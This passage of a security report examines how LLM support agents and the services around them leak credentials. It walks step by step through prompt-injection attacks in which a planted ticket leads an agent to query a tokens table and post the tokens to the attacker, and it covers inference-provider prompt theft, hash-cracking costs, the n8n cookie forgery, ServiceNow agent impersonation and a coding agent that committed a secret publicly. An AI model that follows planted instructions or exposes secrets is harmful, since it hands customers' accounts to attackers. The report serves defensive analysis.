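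Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He argues that the only reliable way to prevent these attacks is to remove one of the three, and that the way out is generally the easiest to remove. Fernhill's agent has all three. The trifecta describes theft by planted text, but a routine leak can happen without any untrusted text. Most companies also can't stop their agents from sending data to the company that runs the model.

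### From a planted ticket to tokens on a customer's screen

The TrendAI demonstration closest to Fernhill uses a support agent and a PostgreSQL database. The agent reads tickets from the database and writes its answers to a comments table, which customers can see on the support site. The same database has a tokens table with login tokens, session tokens and API keys. Customers can't read this table, but the agent's service account can. The agent connects through an MCP server set to read-only, which should let it read everything without making changes.

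1. The attacker submits a ticket through the normal form. It is written like an internal procedure for handling tickets and contains no code that a web filter would block.
2. The agent starts its normal job, which is to read the next ticket, understand the problem and reply in the comments. The text of the ticket enters the context window as a tool result.
3. The model follows the planted text and queries the tokens table. The service account has permission, so the database returns every token, and the program adds them to the context window.
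4. The model makes a second tool call, which writes the tokens into the comments on the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opens his ticket on the support site and reads them.

The agent needed only two database calls. TrendAI gives no success rate for this attack, so its example shows that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed.

The read-only setting should have blocked step 4, but it failed because the MCP server, not the database, enforced it. The server placed each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit. But it passed on the model's text unchanged and accepted several commands at once, so the text could end the read-only transaction and run the remaining commands in an ordinary one. If the service account had not had permission to write, the database would have refused the write however the attacker arranged the commands.

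The original server had been out of support since July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog publicly described the bug that August. A packaged copy with the same bug stayed on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software, until after TrendAI reported it in January 2026. The copy had more than 100,000 downloads, but that number doesn't measure how many companies connected it to an agent that reads messages from strangers.

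The flaw may matter less than the demonstration suggests. The agent's job is to post comments, and TrendAI doesn't explain how the agent would normally do that over a read-only connection. A working support agent needs some permission to write comments, and an attacker could use that permission without any bug. The more serious failure is in step 3, where the database returned the tokens because its rules allowed it.

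Role-based permissions would have prevented the leak in this demonstration. The tokens were in their own table, which an agent that answers tickets doesn't need to read. If the administrator had denied the agent access to that table, step 3 would have returned an error and there would have been no tokens to post. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, argues that role-based permissions don't help against such attacks because they control which tables an agent can use, not which rows. But Park assumes that the developer had already given the agent only the permissions it needed, and the account in the demonstration had more.

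His argument is stronger where the sensitive data is in a table that the agent must use. Even without the tokens table, planted text could have led the agent to copy other customers' tickets, and any passwords in them, into the attacker's thread. The passport test also had all its records in one table, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because it used SQLite, a database with no built-in user accounts or table permissions. PostgreSQL can let an account add rows to a table without reading existing ones, which might be all the access an agent needs to record new passports.

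### The same leak at Supabase, a year earlier

The security company General Analysis had described a very similar attack in July 2025, which Willison (2025) summarises in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, connected to a Supabase database through MCP, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains planted instructions. Cursor's agent reads a private table of integration tokens and copies the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

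This attack needed no bug, because the agent had permission to write to the database. The roles also differed, according to Pomerium. The attacker used the public form under a role that could only create its own tickets and messages. Human support staff had a role that could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. Only the developer's agent used the service role, which bypasses row-level security. If a member of the support staff had read the same ticket with an agent limited to the support role, the tokens would not have leaked.

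There is no sign that the case had a victim, although Pomerium calls it an "incident". Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes it as a scenario someone could create with a default MCP server.

Pomerium sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that a central gateway is the only workable design. Its shorter-term advice includes making the connection read-only, which would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket. The TrendAI demonstration shows that this works only if the database itself enforces the limit. A read-only agent can still read the tokens and disclose them in a reply, an image address or the text sent to the model's provider.

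### The company that runs the model

Unless a company runs the model on its own machines, the surrounding program has to send the whole context window to an inference provider, the business whose computers run the model. The provider therefore receives any token in a tool result, even if the model never repeats it.

The text may pass through more than one business. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that developers can send requests to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through one connection and passes each request to a provider. Some providers are resellers that forward the request again.

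*Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens to prompts along the way. From July to November 2026, Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. As bait, the prompts contained web addresses that nobody else knew and working access keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each secret went into only one request to one provider, so if someone later opened the address or tried the key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and where they had sent it.

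The clearest results came from the keys. Moore found signs of break-ins at three or more providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the worst case thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an article in Ars Technica, the thieves also looked for stored files and more secrets, and tried to create their own users to keep their access. Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them, so Moore infers that the thieves copied requests as they entered the provider's systems.

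He also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers, and found that whether the bait was used depended on the reseller. According to Cybernews, several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using only ordinary logging functions.

Privacy settings offered little protection. Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, a promise not to store prompts and replies. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses from more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October. They opened those from about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. Some US providers forwarded requests to the same laboratory. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

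An opened address is weaker evidence than a used key, because automatic software that checks or collects links could open it without any person having read the prompt. Even then, the prompt would have gone further than the customer had agreed to. Some visits are hard to explain as routine checks. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* mentions an address that someone in China opened 24 days after the request, and that several other devices opened afterward.

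The experiment doesn't give the probability that a provider will leak a secret. Hundreds of stolen keys are less than 0.1% of nearly two million prompts, but the thefts were concentrated at a few providers, so the risk was far higher there and perhaps zero elsewhere. The experiment also would have missed any thief who copied a key but never tried it, because bait reveals a leak only when someone uses it. Moore wrote the prompts and planted the secrets himself, but that hardly affects the result, because a provider receives a key in the same way whether a person typed it or a tool returned it.

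Dragos sells security products, but companies with nothing to gain from confirming its findings have supported them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers after its own investigation and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary, and OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

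ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the three providers OpenRouter removed as Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter links to incident notices from those companies but hasn't said it removed them, and Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that the notices don't establish that it did.

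The notices describe three different failures. Novita had a routing mistake that sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service from late May to 11 November. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter in October. In *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, Faisal (2026) reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts from June and July in a private repository for testing. One of its coding agents then committed the credential for that repository to a public project on GitHub. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five of the researchers' bait credentials.

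## What one leaked record lets its holder do

The attacker in TrendAI's demonstration got login tokens, session tokens and API keys in his support ticket. Some may have worked immediately, though others may have expired days earlier. The value of a leaked record depends on whose access it gives, how long it works, and whether the system still requires a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone. The durations below are typical, but developers can choose others.

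| Record | Whose access it gives | How long it works | Does a second factor still protect the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext password | The account's owner, also on other sites where she reuses it | Until she changes it, often years | Yes, if the account has one |
| Password hash | Nobody's, unless the attacker guesses the password | As long as the password | Yes, if the account has one |
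| Session token | The logged-in user | Minutes to weeks | No |
| Refresh token | The user, within the permissions she gave an app | Weeks or months | No |
| Reset link | The account's owner | Minutes to a day, for one use | Yes, if the site asks for it after the reset |
| One-time code | The account's owner, usually only together with the password | Minutes, for one use | No, because the code is the second factor |
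| Seed of an authenticator app | Nobody's on its own, the owner's together with the password | Until the owner sets up the app again | No, because the seed produces the codes |
| API or service key | A program or its owner, sometimes with every user's data | Until someone cancels it | Usually there is none |
| Signing key | Any user of the system | Until someone replaces the key | Usually not |
| Personal detail used to verify callers | The account's owner, through customer support | Often for life | Only if support can't switch it off |

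### Passwords, tokens and keys

A stolen password can stay useful for years. *Cracked in under a minute*, a study of 231 million leaked passwords by the security company Kaspersky, puts a password's average life at three to five years. The estimate is rough because Kaspersky inferred it from the years that people include in their passwords. Still, a password that a customer pasted into a Fernhill ticket two years ago could easily work today. If she also uses it for her email, the attacker may go after that account instead of her Fernhill one.

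A stolen session token lets a thief get around the second factor, but only for a limited time. Django's sessions last two weeks by default, and many banks log a customer out after a few idle minutes. Some sites also ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address.

Refresh tokens usually last longer than access tokens. A calendar app might get an access token that works for an hour and a refresh token for requesting the next one. A thief with the refresh token can often keep requesting access tokens for months, although some services also require a secret held by the app.

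An attacker can also keep his access after the stolen credential stops working. During a single session, he might create an API key or register his own phone as the second factor. The thieves who took Moore's bait keys similarly tried to create their own users. The owner therefore has to cancel the leaked credential and also look for whatever the thief added.

An authenticator app shows a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. The app and the server share a secret, the seed, and each computes the code from it:

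code = last six digits of f(seed, number of 30-second intervals since 1970)

The function f is public, so anyone with the seed and a clock can produce every future code. The server needs the seed itself to compute the codes, so it can't store only a one-way hash, as it does with passwords. Developers can encrypt the seed, but some store it in plain text next to the password hash. An attacker who gets such a record and guesses the password from the hash has both factors.

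API keys rarely have a second factor, because the programs that use them often run with nobody present to complete it. They often have no expiry date either. The access they give varies widely. One key may only send delivery notifications, while a Supabase service-role key can read every row in a database.

A signing key can be worse than any of these. Fernhill's session tokens are random, and the server looks each one up in the sessions table. If an attacker invents a token, the server finds no matching row and rejects it. Many other systems write the user's identity into the token and protect it with a signature:

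token = (user, role, expiry time) + signature

The server accepts the identity in a token if the signature matches the key and the token's other values. Someone with the key can therefore name any user, set a distant expiry time and compute a matching signature. They need only an identifier for the user, such as an email address or a user number, and no password or existing session. Most servers treat such a token as a completed login, so they don't ask for a second factor. (The next section describes such a forgery in n8n, a program for automating office tasks.) The forgery fails if the server also checks each token against a list of sessions it has issued, but many developers choose signed tokens to avoid that lookup.

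### Guessing a password from its hash

A thief with a password hash has to guess. If the password is equally likely to be any of N candidates, and he can try R of them per second, he will on average find it halfway through:

average time = N / (2R)

Someone who holds a stolen password hash can test guesses on his own computer, where nothing limits the number of attempts. On a login page, a site can lock an account or add a delay after several wrong guesses. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (Murray and Malone, 2019) calls this defence throttling. If a site allows ten wrong guesses a day, an attacker can make 3,650 in a year. An attacker with the hash and one graphics card can make that many in less than half a second, even if the hash function was designed to be slow.

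The speed R depends mostly on the hash function. MD5 and SHA-256 are fast because their designers wanted programs to fingerprint large files quickly. Bcrypt is deliberately slow, and raising its adjustable work factor by one doubles the computation for each guess. Argon2id also requires a lot of memory for every guess, which removes most of a graphics card's advantage.

*Cracking bcrypt*, by the Swedish password-security software company Specops, assumes that an attacker rents a machine with eight Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards for about $5 an hour. Specops' published cracking times imply about 78,600 guesses a second at a bcrypt cost factor of 10. CyberInsider's *argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end gpus* reports another Specops test on eight such cards, which reached about 221 billion guesses a second for SHA-256 and 490 for Argon2id.

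Take a password of eight random characters, each a capital letter, a small letter or a digit. There are 62⁸ possibilities, or about 2.18 × 10¹⁴. For SHA-256 the average time is

2.18 × 10¹⁴ / (2 × 221 × 10⁹) ≈ 494 seconds, or about 8 minutes

and for bcrypt it is

2.18 × 10¹⁴ / (2 × 78,600) ≈ 1.39 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 44 years.

Specops' own table lists 88 years for this password because it gives the time to try every candidate. The table below adds two more functions and the cost of renting the machine. The MD5 speed is eight times the 219.5 billion guesses a second that Specops measured on one card.

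| Hash function | Guesses per second on eight cards | Average time | Average rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1.76 trillion | 1 minute | $0.09 |
| SHA-256 | 221 billion | 8 minutes | $0.70 |
| bcrypt, cost 10 | 78,600 | 44 years | $1.9 million |
| Argon2id | 490 | 7,100 years | $310 million |

The cost of cracking a hash is a better measure of safety than the time it takes, since an attacker who rents 44 machines could crack the bcrypt hash in about a year for the same total. The cost estimate for Argon2id is probably too high, because a single server processor was about as fast as all eight cards in the Specops test, and an attacker might rent such a processor for less.

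Published bcrypt speeds depend on the cost factor. Benchmarks normally use a cost factor of 5, at which an RTX 5090 makes about 300,000 guesses a second. A cost factor of 10 takes 32 times as much work. In the forum thread *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a user measured about 9,900 guesses a second on each card. Eight cards at that speed would make about 79,000, close to Specops's figure. Expensive AI hardware doesn't help the attacker much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, Nvidia's H200 was slower than the RTX 5090 on every hash function tested.

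Most people don't choose random passwords, so the formula overestimates how long theirs would take to crack. Attackers try common passwords first, then the usual variations, such as a year added at the end. Kaspersky tested its 231 million real passwords, hashed with MD5, on one RTX 5090. Cracking 48% of them would take less than a minute and 60% less than an hour, while 23% would take more than a year.

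These percentages aren't directly shares of users. Kaspersky counted each password once, however many people used it, which understates how common weak passwords are. But some of the passwords probably reached the leaked lists because somebody had already cracked them, which would make the sample weaker than average.

A slow hash makes passwords of moderate strength much harder to crack. One card can make about 13 trillion MD5 guesses in a minute, but it would need some 42 years to make as many against bcrypt at cost 10. No practical hash function can protect a very common password, though. The same card could try a list of ten million passwords against one bcrypt hash in 17 minutes. Against Argon2id, the machine with eight cards would finish the list in under six hours.

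Kaspersky notes that cracking a whole set of hashes takes hardly longer than cracking one, because the attacker can compare each guess with all of them. This is true of plain MD5, but functions such as bcrypt mix a salt, a random value stored with the hash, into each password, so the attacker has to repeat every guess for every user. The salt doesn't slow down an attacker who has one user's record and wants only her password.

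### When the stored hash works like a password

In some systems an attacker who has a password hash can log in without guessing the password. With NTLM, an older Windows login protocol that Microsoft is phasing out, the server sends a random number and the user's computer replies with a value computed from that number and the password hash. The computation doesn't use the password itself, so anyone with the hash can produce a correct reply. Security people call this "pass the hash". Even a password of 40 random characters doesn't prevent it, and NTLM logins don't usually involve a second factor.

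Web developers can recreate the problem by having the browser hash the password and the server compare the result directly with the stored hash. This is meant to keep the password off the network, but it lets an attacker log in by sending a stolen hash. Fernhill's server hashes whatever arrives from the login form, so a stolen hash typed into the form would be hashed again and wouldn't match the stored one.

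### Reset links and the Instagram takeovers

A password reset link contains a random value that lets whoever holds it choose a new password. These links usually arrive by email, so an agent that can read a mailbox may be able to open every account whose reset links go there. The link doesn't need to exist before the attack, because an attacker can request a reset and then try to get the agent to pass on the message.

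*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes this weakness in support inboxes. Companies often use their support address to register accounts with other services, such as social networks, so login codes for those accounts arrive in the same inbox as customer complaints. An agent that reads the inbox and follows planted instructions can disclose a code while it is still valid. Searching Fernhill's database for stored secrets wouldn't reveal this risk.

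In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts with reset links that Meta's support system sent them. Meta had announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts in March, including help with password resets. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how attackers asked the assistant to connect someone else's account to their own email address. The system sent that address a confirmation code and then a reset link. The attackers took the Obama White House account and short usernames that they could resell, two of which were reportedly worth more than $1 million together.

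Meta told the attorney general of Maine that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate part of the code meant the system didn't check the address in the request against the one on file (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). Meta has since disabled the assistant and removed that code.

The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Its notice reports 20,225 affected accounts. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta considers this an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report of about 34,000 affected users, but also puts the number of compromised accounts at roughly 20,000.

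The sources disagree about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attackers. The Decoder's early article says they bypassed it entirely. Meta's notice, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), says that an attacker could log in after the reset only "if the account holder had not enabled 2FA". Meta's version is more likely to be right, despite the company's reason to play down the damage, because the notice is a legal filing written after an investigation, while the early article relied on what outsiders could see. If Meta is right, a phone code protected accounts even though the support system had given the attacker a working reset link.

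Meta's account of the attack fits the confused deputy problem better than prompt injection, the term The Decoder uses, because the assistant could start a change that the person in the chat had no right to make. If the recovery system would send a link to any address, the attackers didn't need to make the model break its rules. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would have had the same result. Comparing two email addresses would have prevented the takeovers, whereas training the model to refuse suspicious requests more often might only have reduced their number.

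### Personal details as credentials

If a company changes the email address on an account because a caller knew the owner's date of birth, it is using the date of birth as a credential, although nobody stores it like one. Family and colleagues know it, other companies have it on file, and the owner can't change it after a leak. The data exposed in the Instagram takeovers included dates of birth and phone numbers, which an attacker could try at the victim's bank or phone company.

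Security questions have the same weakness. Raponi and Di Pietro (2019) observe in *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* that these questions only work if nobody but the account holder can answer them, but that many of the answers are on social networks.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire list booking references, billing postcodes and the last four digits of a US Social Security number among the details that automated phone systems ask for. In one case they took over an account by repeatedly guessing the four digits, which have only 10,000 possible combinations. If a phone system allows three guesses per call and resets the count with each call, an attacker needs about 1,700 calls on average, which a computer can make. A limit on guesses only works if it applies to the whole account, across chat, phone and email. The researchers don't name the company, and its phone system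 may not have used a language model, but a chat agent that asks the same question has the same problem.

An agent weakens a login further if it can reveal the details it uses to verify customers. Suppose Fernhill lets customers who have lost access to their email prove who they are with an order number and a postcode. Both are in the orders table, which the agent can read. A stranger who has found Dana's order number on a discarded parcel label could ask the agent where the parcel is going. The agent looks up the order and gives the address. In a second chat, the stranger offers the postcode from that address as proof that he is Dana and asks for a new email address on the account. Fernhill then sends the reset link to his address.

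Neither reply looks like a leaked password, so a filter that searches for keys and long random strings would let both through. The developers could forbid the agent to give out addresses, but then it couldn't tell customers where their parcels are going. It would be safer to stop accepting the postcode as proof of identity.

Corrections can leak details too. An agent that replies "the year is right, but the month isn't" makes a date of birth much easier to guess. A 60-year range contains about 21,900 possible dates. If the agent confirms the day, month and year separately, an attacker needs at most 31 + 12 + 60 = 103 guesses.

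Some evidence suggests that support agents will disclose customer details in bulk. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports a test in which Zenity researchers built a copy of a customer-service agent and connected it to a practice version of Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. They got the agent to hand over complete records. The test involved no real customers and didn't measure how often a live agent would do this. But a complete customer record probably contains most of what a support desk would ask a caller.

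### One users row against one sessions row

Suppose an attacker gets a single row from Fernhill's database, and Fernhill hashes passwords with bcrypt at cost 10.

An attacker who gets Dana's row from the users table has her name, email address, role and password hash. Her password is a pet's name followed by a year, and she has no second factor. With one graphics card, he will probably find the password within hours, and he can then log in as Dana until she changes it. If she had used a password manager to generate a password of 16 random characters, he would never find it.

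The staff member who logs in with a password and a phone code is safer, even if her password is as weak as Dana's. Her row is still useful to the attacker because it contains her role and email address, so he knows whom to target with a fake login page.

Someone with a row from the sessions table doesn't have to guess anything. He loads the token into his browser and is logged in as Dana or the staff member, regardless of their passwords and second factors. But the session may end that evening, or it may have expired before he got the row. Django, for instance, leaves expired sessions in the table until someone runs a cleanup command.

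The sessions table identifies each user, and the users table gives that user's role, so an attacker who can query both can find an administrator who is logged in at that moment. This is one reason a general query tool is riskier than a leak of random rows.

### When one record is enough

One leaked record is enough to gain access if the system still accepts it and requires no other proof. This is true of a live session token, a working API key, or a plaintext password for an account without a second factor. The attacker gets the permissions of one user or program. For most Fernhill customers, those permissions give access to an address and a list of tents.

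An attacker needs a more powerful record than a customer's session token to get into every account. A signing key lets him create a login for any user he can name. An administrator's session may let him change other people's email addresses and reset their passwords. A database key that can read the sessions table gives him the token of everyone who is logged in. Warnings that a credential leak exposes "any user" are accurate for records like these but exaggerated for a customer's session token.

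A leaked record isn't enough to log in if it has expired or its owner has cancelled it. Nor is a bcrypt or Argon2id hash of a long random password, unless the system accepts the hash itself. A service can also tie a token to one device so that a copy won't work on another.

A slow hash protects passwords less well when the whole users table leaks. Suppose Fernhill has 50,000 customers and an attacker tries only the 1,000 most common passwords against each customer's hash. That is 50 million guesses, which take one graphics card less than an hour and a half at bcrypt cost 10. If one customer in 200 uses a password from the list, the attacker gets 250 passwords.

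## Three cases in which one secret opened many accounts

Guessing common passwords opens only the accounts of people who chose them, but in the three cases below, one secret let an outsider act as any user they could identify. The cases involve n8n, an office-automation program; ServiceNow, which large companies use to handle internal support requests; and RedAmon, an open-source platform whose agents test computer systems for weaknesses. A chatbot disclosed the secret only in the n8n case.

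### n8n: a forged administrator's cookie

Users of n8n build workflows from ready-made steps, such as a web form, a database query or a call to a language model. To run these workflows, an n8n server stores credentials for the services they connect to, which may include a company's file storage, customer database and payment provider.

In January 2026 the data-security company Cyera disclosed CVE-2026-21858, a flaw in n8n with a severity score of 10 out of 10. In *Ni8mare*, Dor Attias (2026) describes how he found the flaw and used it to become administrator of an n8n server. His example is a company knowledge base. Employees upload documents through an n8n form, and a language model uses them to answer employees' questions in a chat.

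The attack used a web flaw, not prompt injection. When someone uploads a file, n8n normally saves it under a random name in a temporary folder and records the location. A later step copies the file from that location into the workflow. The code for forms didn't check that a submission contained an upload, so an attacker could submit a made-up record with the location of a file already on the server. n8n then copied that file into the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it.

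The attacker still had to see what was in the file, and in Attias's example he could ask the chatbot. He didn't have to trick the model, because it was meant to answer questions about whatever was in the knowledge base.

The attack had four steps:

1. Attias used the form to load n8n's own database into the knowledge base.
2. He asked the chatbot for the administrator's user ID, email address and password hash.
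3. He loaded n8n's configuration file in the same way and asked for the secret key in it.
4. From these values he computed a session cookie for the administrator and put it in his browser. The server accepted it, and he was logged in.

### What the cookie contained

Unlike Fernhill's random session tokens, n8n's session cookie is a signed token:

cookie = (user ID, fragment) + signature

fragment = first 10 characters of SHA-256(email address, stored password)

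The "stored password" is the hash n8n keeps in its database, not the password the user types. The server computes the signature with a secret key that differs for each installation. The fragment probably exists so that old cookies stop working when a user changes her password.

An attacker who has only the signing key can sign any cookie, but he doesn't know the right fragment. The server can compute the fragment from the user's record and reject a cookie with the wrong one. If the ten characters are hexadecimal, there are 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible fragments. At 1,000 attempts a second, he would need about 17 years on average to find the right one.

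An attacker who has only the user's record can compute the fragment but not the signature. He would have to guess the password from its hash and then go through the login page, where a second factor might stop him.

With both pieces, he doesn't need to guess anything. The fragment uses the stored hash directly, so even a long random password gives no protection, as with "pass the hash".

Requiring two pieces helped little, because the same flaw exposed both. The Docker version of n8n keeps the database and the configuration file in the same folder. Attias limits his attack to installations that keep both on the server's own disk. If a company's database was on another machine, the flaw would have exposed the key but not, at least directly, the user records.

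As administrator, Attias could create a workflow that ran commands on the server. A real attacker could also have tried to steal the credentials for every service connected to n8n and use them to get into those services.

### Which n8n servers were at risk

According to n8n's *Security Advisory*, the flaw affected versions 1.65 to 1.120.4, and version 1.121.0 fixed it on 18 November 2025. All 2.x versions include the fix. The official record, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026), gives the same range.

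Some secondary accounts list the wrong affected versions. The Hacker News' *Critical n8n Vulnerability (CVSS 10.0) Allows Unauthenticated Attackers to Take Full Control* (2026) gives them as those "prior to and including 1.65.0", which is almost the reverse of the correct range. Someone running version 1.100 would wrongly conclude that their server was safe. AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-21858)* makes a less dangerous mistake by counting 1.121.0 as affected while also recommending it as the fix.

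The company updated its cloud customers' servers, but people who ran their own had to install the new version. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes N8n Instances to Takeover Attacks* reports that those who couldn't do so immediately could close their public forms and webhooks (addresses where n8n receives messages from other programs).

n8n waited seven weeks after the fix to announce the flaw, so that customers could update before attackers learned of it. Many didn't. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reports that the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation counted 59,559 vulnerable servers on 11 January 2026, four days after the announcement. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 26,512. Censys searched by version number, and Shadowserver may have done the same, so these counts probably include many servers without a public form.

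King (2026), who works for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, argues in *The Ni8mare Test* that the danger was much smaller than the headlines suggested. He points out that an attacker needs a form open to the public and a way to read the stolen file. A search found about 70,000 n8n servers, but only 76 with n8n's chat component. None of Horizon3.ai's customers had a vulnerable setup, even those running an affected version.

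King's evidence makes Attias's estimate of 100,000 affected servers look far too high. But 76 is probably too low, because a chatbot isn't the only way to get the file back. n8n describes workflows that return a file to whoever filled in the form, which would let an attacker read the server's files without a language model. n8n's list of vulnerable workflows leaves out the chat route that Attias used, so an owner who relied on the list could miss a dangerous setup. The number of servers that attackers could have taken over is unknown.

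Attackers have tried to use the flaw. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) reports that, on the day of the announcement, another researcher published a working exploit that combined it with a second n8n flaw. Exploiting the second flaw normally requires a login, which the forged cookie supplies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* also warned of public exploits.

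A day after the announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)*, Shadowserver's decoy servers first detected attacks on 27 January 2026 and were still detecting them on 20 July, when they received 53 connections. VulnCheck's *n8n needs more kev* also reports exploitation in the wild, based on the company's own decoys. A decoy records only attempts against itself, so this evidence doesn't show how many real servers attackers took over.

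### ServiceNow: a shared secret and an email address

The ServiceNow case shows how much an attacker can do with a secret that many customers share, though no agent leaked anything.

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is a chatbot that employees use for tasks such as ordering a laptop or reporting a fault. Many of them write to it from Slack or Microsoft Teams, where a program passes their messages to ServiceNow. The program sends a fixed secret to show that it is approved. ServiceNow identifies the employee through account linking, which matches the Slack or Teams user to a ServiceNow account.

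Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were weak in the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The secret was the same in every customer's system, and account linking required only an email address. An outsider who knew the secret could send messages that ServiceNow treated as coming from any employee whose address he knew. He never reached a login page, so the employee's password and second factor didn't stop him.

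Costello told TechInformed that the secret was in effect a password for outside programs such as Slack. A customer normally keeps such a password private, but someone who found this secret in one company's system could presumably use it against another's.

The two weaknesses would have done limited damage on their own. An attacker could have written to a company's support staff in an administrator's name and asked for an account. But ServiceNow sent the replies to a preset address that the attacker didn't control, so he couldn't hold a conversation.

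AI agents made the problem much more serious. Through the same connection, an attacker could start an agent that acted with the impersonated user's permissions. This worked with any active agent, even one the company had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow's AI application also came with an example agent that could create records in any table.

Costello posed as an administrator and told this agent to create a new user with administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello couldn't see the questions, but he knew roughly when they would come, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval. He had given the new user his own email address, which let him set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and log in.

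The confirmation step gave no protection because the agent asked for approval in the same conversation, where ServiceNow already treated the user as the administrator. A request sent to the real administrator's phone might have stopped the attack.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. It updated the systems it hosts, while customers who run their own had to install new versions. Costello considers this only a partial fix, because customers can themselves build equally powerful agents and equally weak connections. He recommends requiring a second factor when ServiceNow links an account, which would have blocked the impersonation even if the attacker had the secret.

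AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells protection for ServiceNow's agents. The official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-12420 (GCVE, 2026), is more restrained. It rates the severity at 9.3 and describes an outsider who can impersonate another user and do whatever that user is allowed to do, which is nearly everything if the user is an administrator.

The number of companies exposed is also unclear. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because they all received the example agent, but according to AppOmni's own write-up, the attack worked only on systems where the connections for AI agents were active. Nearly half of AppOmni's customers in the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, use ServiceNow's Virtual Agent and AI products.

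There is no known abuse of the ServiceNow flaw. The GCVE record includes a CISA note from 14 January 2026 that lists no exploitation, although the similar note about n8n was out of date within three weeks. Past attacks might also be hard to find, because ServiceNow's conversation logs don't show whether someone was impersonating the user. Costello advises looking for an unfamiliar network address behind an administrator's actions, or a new account with an outside email address. But ServiceNow had fixed the systems it hosts more than ten weeks before the flaw became public, so attackers who learned of it from the announcement were too late to use it on those systems.

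### RedAmon: an internal key that skips the login check

A red team attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Some open-source platforms now use LLM agents for this work. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of these platforms in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*.

Most of these platforms have an orchestrator, which runs the model's loop and stores the results, and a worker, which executes the agent's commands. The worker usually runs in a container, an isolated environment on the user's machine. It is also the part that connects to the system under test, whose owner may be hostile. The researchers assumed that a hostile owner had tricked the agent into running a program on the worker, and examined which secrets the owner could reach from there.

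He could reach secrets on eleven of the twelve platforms:

| What an attacker on the worker could reach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| All secrets on the user's machine | 8 |
| Keys for the language model's provider, and in RedAmon's case also other users' data | 3 |
| Nothing, as far as the researchers found | 1 |

On many platforms, the developers had put the worker and the orchestrator in one container, so a program on the worker could read the orchestrator's keys. Three of the platforms had no container. The attacker could also find records of earlier tests, which may include other organisations' passwords and unfixed weaknesses.

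These results, including the figure of eleven out of twelve, measure what an attacker can reach after taking control of the worker, not how often an agent discloses a secret in a reply. Pasquini and colleagues work for Cracken, which sells its own AI platform for security testing and so benefits if free alternatives look unsafe. But they tested the platforms with optional protections switched on, and they explain the mechanism behind each example so that other researchers can check it.

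RedAmon's developers put the worker and the orchestrator in separate containers but gave both the same internal key, stored in an environment variable, so that the platform's parts could communicate. RedAmon's web application skips its login check for any request that contains this key, on every API route (the addresses through which programs read and change its data).

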